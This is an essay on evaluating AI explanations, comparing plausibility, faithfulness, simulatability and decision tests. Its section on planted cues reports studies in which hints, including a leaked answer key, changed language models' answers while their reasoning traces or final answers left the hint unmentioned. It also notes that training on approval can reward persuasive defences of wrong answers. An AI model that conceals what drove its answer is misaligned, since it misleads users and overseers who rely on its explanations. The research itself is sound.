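The first formula also assumes that acceptance is unrelated to whether the person is right, not just to whether the AI is. Suppose the person always knows when their own answer is right, uses it in those cases, and accepts the AI's answer otherwise. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the person accepts 30% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so acceptance is unrelated to whether the AI is right. Yet the team's accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that acceptance depends only on how plausible the explanation is. It therefore applies to people who judge the AI by its explanations, but not to people who use it mainly when they are stuck.

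### Choosing explanations that people approve of

If researchers choose between explanation methods by how convincing people find them, they may end up with more misleading explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg see an ethical issue in pursuing plausibility at all, because a system built for plausibility is designed to persuade people that a decision is correct.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives a numerical argument in which an AI is right 90% of the time. The most convincing explanation method makes doctors accept the AI's answer in five more cases out of 100 than the next most convincing method does, regardless of whether the answer is right. On average, 0.5 of those five extra answers will be wrong, so doctors accept more wrong answers.

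That is correct, but the other 4.5 answers are right. Doctors who get only 70% of cases right on their own would make 1.5 errors in the five cases instead of 0.5. Misleading explanations would then become more common while decisions improved. With doctors who are right 95% of the time, the same change would add errors. The argument shows that the AI would cause more mistakes, but whether the total number of mistakes rises depends on what people would have decided without it.

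The paper also tests the claim on data, using 16 attribution methods to explain five similar brain-tumour classifiers. It measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that lay inside tumour outlines drawn by people. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the classifier's probability for the true answer by more than 0.75, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce a larger number of misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

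Most of this correlation follows from the definition of a misleading explanation. The classifiers' answers were the same for every method, so only plausibility could differ between methods, and an explanation with a plausibility below 0.75 could not count as misleading. The result does show that none of the more plausible methods avoided the problem by being convincing mainly when the classifier was right. But no person saw these explanations, so the result isn't evidence that anyone would have been misled.

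An invented example shows why it matters whether people approve of explanations more often when the answer is correct. An AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right 70% of the time. The person accepts the AI's answer whenever its explanation is convincing.

| Method | Convincing when the AI is right | Convincing when the AI is wrong | Overall approval | Wrong answers accepted | Team accuracy |
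|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 54% | 6 | 0.802 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 88% | 16 | 0.804 |
| C | 90% | 30% | 78% | 6 | 0.874 |

Replacing A with C raises approval without adding misleading explanations, so higher approval is not harmful in itself. But a researcher who looks only at approval will choose B, which has by far the most misleading explanations and is hardly more useful than A. To find C, the researcher has to measure approval separately for right and wrong answers.

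There is some evidence on whether approval tracks correctness. For brain scans, the 16-method comparison cites two earlier studies by the same team. One found no difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions, and the other found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the AI's decision. For written explanations, the table below gives shares calculated from figures published by Palod and colleagues. Half of all the answers were wrong, and a perfect guide to correctness would have 0% in the second column.

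| Explanation | Wrong answers among those rated helpful | Wrong answers among those rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 45% | 56% |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 53% |
| Explanation in favour | 49% | 53% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 57% |

Approval was a poor guide to correctness in every condition, and among the poorest for explanations in favour of the answer, which people rated helpful most often. Anyone who chose the type of explanation by these ratings would have picked the only type that led people to accept more wrong answers.

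The same reasoning applies to training a model to produce explanations that raters like. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, training rewards a convincing defence of a wrong answer as much as one of a right answer. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made their explanations in favour of an answer so persuasive, but they did not compare models with and without it. If developers instead train the answering model to use the evidence people use, it may make fewer mistakes, and its explanations would then become more convincing because more of its answers are right.

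### Explanations that help people catch errors

In the exam experiment, seeing arguments for and against an answer led readers to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The argument against an answer was not always strong. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, it mostly listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, though this still gave readers something specific to check.

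How much the arguments helped seems to depend on what people already knew. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Participant's view of the problem | No explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 64.0% |
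| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 56.7% |

The first row probably rests on very few judgments, since the researchers chose problems that most participants could not solve. But it fits the ratings of everyday answers, where people already had a good idea of what was right. Reading both sides reduced the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers from 1.77 to 0.97 for social situations and from 1.94 to 1.46 for common sense. A second argument can give people a reason for doubt when they have little idea of the answer, but it may make people who already know the answer doubt something true.

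A bad explanation can also warn readers that the answer may be wrong. Participants accepted 35.6% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful and 86.7% when they found it helpful, but their judgments were right more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7% versus 55.8%). They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. Still, if confused reasoning sometimes reveals an error, polishing it could make the error harder to notice.

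Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of how people rely on language models' answers to general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A source lets readers check an answer without depending on the model's argument.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how a model reached its answer. In medicine, a model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They have not tested this, and the results for people who already knew the answer are a reason to test it with experienced doctors before assuming it would help them.

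## What comparison with people can measure, and what to test beside it

Some systems exist to find evidence for a reader. A fact-checker who enters a claim wants the sentence that supports or refutes it, and a doctor reviewing a drug wants the passage of a trial report that gives the result. Both will judge the evidence themselves, so they have little reason to care how the system found it. Comparing the system's selections with those of competent people therefore directly tests what they need.

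DeYoung and colleagues point out that the quality of a highlight, and the right way to score it, depend on its intended use. The fact-checker needs only one sufficient sentence, so it is fair to compare the system's choice with the closest of several human rationales. The doctor may need every reported result, which calls for exhaustive annotation and close attention to recall. In either case, a high score supports only the claim that the system finds passages people accept as evidence. A developer who displays the passage under the heading "Why the system reached this verdict" is making a claim about the model that the agreement score does not support.

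### Faithfulness first, then agreement

Developers also want to know whether a model uses the same evidence as people. An agreement score can help answer this only if the explanation shows what the model relied on, so this needs to be tested first.

Suppose a classifier relies on the reviewers' complaints in 70 of 100 negative reviews and on the director's name in the other 30. Method A highlights whatever the classifier relied on, and method B always highlights the complaints, as people do. A researcher who compares the methods by agreement will choose B, which matches people on all 100 reviews, and will miss the classifier's reliance on the director's name. A researcher who tests faithfulness first will find that deleting the complaints from those 30 reviews doesn't change the classifier's answers, and will reject B. Method A's agreement with people on 70 reviews then shows how often the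 classifier relies on the same evidence as people.

Testing in this order has four possible outcomes:

| Faithfulness test | Agreement | What the researcher may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | High | On these inputs, the model relied on evidence that people also use. | Whether the answer is right, and whether the model also used something else |
| Passed | Low | The model relied on something people did not mark. | Whether that is a shortcut, or good evidence that the annotators missed |
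| Failed | High | The explanation gives reasons that people find natural. | What the model relied on |
| Failed | Low | Very little. | Whether the model, the explanation method or the test is at fault |

A faithful explanation with low agreement is often the most useful result for someone trying to improve a model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* notes that an implausible explanation of a right answer can reveal a bias or new knowledge. To find out which, the researcher can ask people whether the highlighted words count as evidence, as readers would say of "miserable" but not of "Corwin".

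An explanation that closely matches human explanations is still useful even if it isn't faithful to the classifier. Anyone can check that the Corwin review calls the pacing miserable, and that this is a reason to call the review negative. But the explanation doesn't help a developer predict how the classifier will label a review of Corwin's next film, and nobody should present it as the classifier's reasons.

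When an explanation fails both tests, the researcher can't conclude that the model relies on strange words, because that would require a faithful explanation, which they don't have. The removal test may also be at fault, so it is worth trying a different kind of test before discarding the explanation.

### Planting the cause

In a planted-cue test, the experimenter has the model answer a question, then answer it again with an added cue that points to a particular option, such as a note that a professor favours B. If the answer switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. An agreement score would penalise that explanation, because a person explaining the correct answer would give reasons from the subject and not mention the professor.

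*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the test and found that such cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) applied six kinds of cue to two models that write a reasoning trace before answering. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

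Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues always pointed to a wrong option. The table shows how often the models' traces acknowledged the cue, measured in two ways.

| Cue | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
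| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is the cue acknowledged most often under one method and second least often under the other. The keyword search counted any trace with a phrase such as "professor said", while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A trace that mentions the professor but gives other grounds for the same option can therefore pass the keyword search and fail Claude's check. Readers need to know the counting rule to interpret the percentage.

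Some of the answers may also have changed by chance, because Young compared only one run with the cue to one without it. A sixth cue, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row happened by chance, and none of those traces mentioned the cue, the rate for the remaining cases would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt told them to select one answer, not to list what influenced them. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually learns nothing about the cue.

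The results also depend on which cues the experimenter chooses. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a test that uses only wrong hints may overstate how often a model acknowledges hints. Most studies put the cue in the user's message, but *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the cue's placement and wording also affect the results.

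Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a cue may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They tested three small models, whose traces left out the cue in at least 80% of the relevant cases. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and cue. In those cases, the model had therefore used the trace's reasoning, even though it did not mention the cue.

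They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to almost 0.9 for a Gemma model, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other cues, extra attempts made little difference. Even 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

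$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

and a user normally reads only one trace.

When an explanation omits the cue that decided the answer, the omission matters to anyone deciding whether to trust that answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission does not make the rest of the explanation false. Mentioning the cue does not show that the rest is faithful, either.

### Predicting what the model will do

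Planted cues may become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have nothing to test when a model ignores the cue. In Young's tests, the cues still changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues prefer to measure simulatability, or how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict what the model will do.

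The predictor, a person or another model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question, both with and without the explanation. For the classifier that relies on the director's name, the highlight "Corwin" helps the predictor see that changing the name will change the answer. A highlight on the two complaints matches the human reader's perfectly but leads to the wrong prediction.

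Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, and the normalised gain is 0.33.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from real records, such as those of two patients who differed in at most two features. Five language models made the predictions, and every tested model's explanations made those predictions more accurate. The increases ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

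Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle is an ordinary human reason, so the explanation might well have scored high on agreement with human explanations.

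An explanation can help a predictor without containing information specific to the model. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 35.9% with the GPT-5 models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across five model families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from information that another model could supply. Human-written explanations of the same answers would also be a useful comparison. If they helped predictors just as much, the model's own explanations would add nothing about the model beyond what people could supply.

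These predictors were language models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. The explanations made them much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

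In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of two language-model judges by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average. Part of that gain may have come from the judges guessing more often. Without an explanation, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one type of yes/no question, which is below chance, probably because declining to answer counted as an error. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Results from language-model judges are therefore a poor guide to what human users would learn.

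Hong and Roth use a participant's comment to illustrate how a persuasive detail in an explanation can lead someone to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Simulatability can also compare kinds of explanation that agreement scores can't easily put on one scale. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth tested three small open models on questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

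| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, by an attribution method | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution result reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, by the same attribution method | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent rewording was much less useful than a fixed template that named the sentence, so better prose did not make the explanation better. The result for reasoning traces is harder to interpret. In one published example, the altered question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the trace begins with a statement that the passage doesn't mention such an office. That looks like reasoning about the altered question, although the trace should explain the answer to the original one. If many traces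 were like this, the predictor could often get the answer directly from the trace. Llama's traces also raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models, so much of the traces' value came from information about the passage.

### Whether people catch more errors

Many users need to know when to reject a model's answer more than they need to predict the model. A decision test measures this directly. People judge a mix of right and wrong answers, some with explanations and some without, and the researcher counts how many of each kind they accept. The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues was a decision test.

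A good decision test also records what people thought before they saw the AI's answer, then asks whether they accept that answer. The study of neurosurgeons recorded their initial views but didn't ask whether they accepted the AI's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest measuring time, workload, how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, and harmful overrides, where someone replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

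The task can be to find a bias instead of an error. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that concealed unfair features increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. The explanations would have looked successful if judged by ratings of trust, but they would have failed if the students' task had been to decide whether the model was fair.

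Experiments with people are expensive and can cover only a few methods. The paper proposes first filtering methods by how well plausibility correlates with what users need to detect, such as whether the AI is wrong. An agreement score is useful for this if it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, whatever its average. Researchers can then test the most promising methods on people.

Explanations that pass a decision test still need a faithfulness test, which Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, with its random highlights, would fail despite passing the first.

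### How much weight to give agreement

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proposes dropping plausibility as a criterion for explanation methods and using it only as a step towards measuring usefulness. The paper compares an explanation to a statistical test, which should help someone check a hypothesis without favouring either result. A method chosen because its explanations look plausible favours the hypothesis that the model is right.

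The paper also argues that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. For example, a model might identify a bee by the flower beneath it. A heat map over the flower may only confuse people, but adding a label that names the flower lets them see what the model did and why that is a bad way to recognise bees. Choosing methods by their agreement with human explanations would discourage explanations like this one. The preference for plausible explanations also exists outside academic papers. In a study of 25 machine learning practitioners that the paper cites, 32% chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

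This is a strong case against ranking explanation methods by agreement, but a weaker one against the other uses. The paper accepts that training a model towards human evidence may improve the model. Its argument concerns explanations of a model's decisions, so it does not apply to a system that finds passages for a fact-checker.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would keep measuring plausibility, but they want researchers to use several valid reference rationales where people reasonably differ and have domain experts validate them. They also want evaluations to cover "actionability", meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and take effective action.

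They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also consider the existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for language models and recommend treating self-explanations as arguments. These positions are consistent only if one distinguishes between kinds of action. A doctor who reads that a patient's potassium is high needs only a valid explanation, because she can check the laboratory result and act on it, whatever the model relied on. A developer who changes the training data because of an explanation needs a faithful one, because the change depends on the explanation describing the model.

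They doubt self-explanations partly because they think language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations is evidence against the strongest form of that claim. It appeared even in Gemma 3 models, which don't write a reasoning trace that they could later consult.

DeYoung and colleagues declined to choose a main score for ERASER. They called its ranking of models a "results board" instead of a leaderboard, and released the test data publicly partly because they did not think the choice of scores was settled. That was sensible in 2019, but when a set of scores has no stated purpose, authors can emphasise whichever score favours their method. They have less freedom to do that if they name the intended use first.

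### What to report with an agreement score

The table shows what a report should state, using invented results for a classifier of 500 film reviews.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Does the classifier rely on the words that readers treat as evidence? |
| Annotators and instructions | Three readers saw the correct label, had to mark all the evidence for it, and could drag the mouse across phrases. |
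| Rule for combining annotators | The researchers scored the highlights against each reader separately and averaged the results. |
| Agreement score | Token F1 of 0.55 |
| Chance baselines | 0.20 for the same number of random words, 0.33 for highlighting everything |
| Human baseline | 0.61 between pairs of readers |
| Right and wrong answers | 0.57 on 450 right answers, 0.37 on 50 wrong ones |
| Separate faithfulness test | Deleting the highlighted words changed the label in 48% of reviews. Deleting as many random words changed it in 6%. |

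The human baseline has to be calculated the same way as the machine's score, because a majority vote is easier to match than a single reader's judgment.

Accuracy needs a separate score because models that differ in accuracy can agree equally well with human explanations. On e-SNLI, two of the systems DeYoung and colleagues tested had almost the same token F1 against human highlights (0.692 and 0.701), but their prediction scores were 0.917 and 0.733.

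The results on wrong answers need separate treatment because the readers marked evidence for the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, a highlight that matches theirs points to evidence against its decision. The classifier may have used those words but counted them toward the wrong label, as with "numerous flaws" in a favourable review, or the explanation method may have highlighted words that the classifier did not use. Running the faithfulness test on those 50 reviews alone would help distinguish these two possibilities.

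In this example, the faithfulness test supports only part of the claim in the first row. The highlighted words mattered far more than random ones, but in 52% of the reviews the label stayed the same without them. The classifier may have found more evidence of the same kind in those reviews, or it may have relied on something else, such as the director's name. Replacing the directors' names in those reviews and rerunning the classifier would test whether it relied on them.
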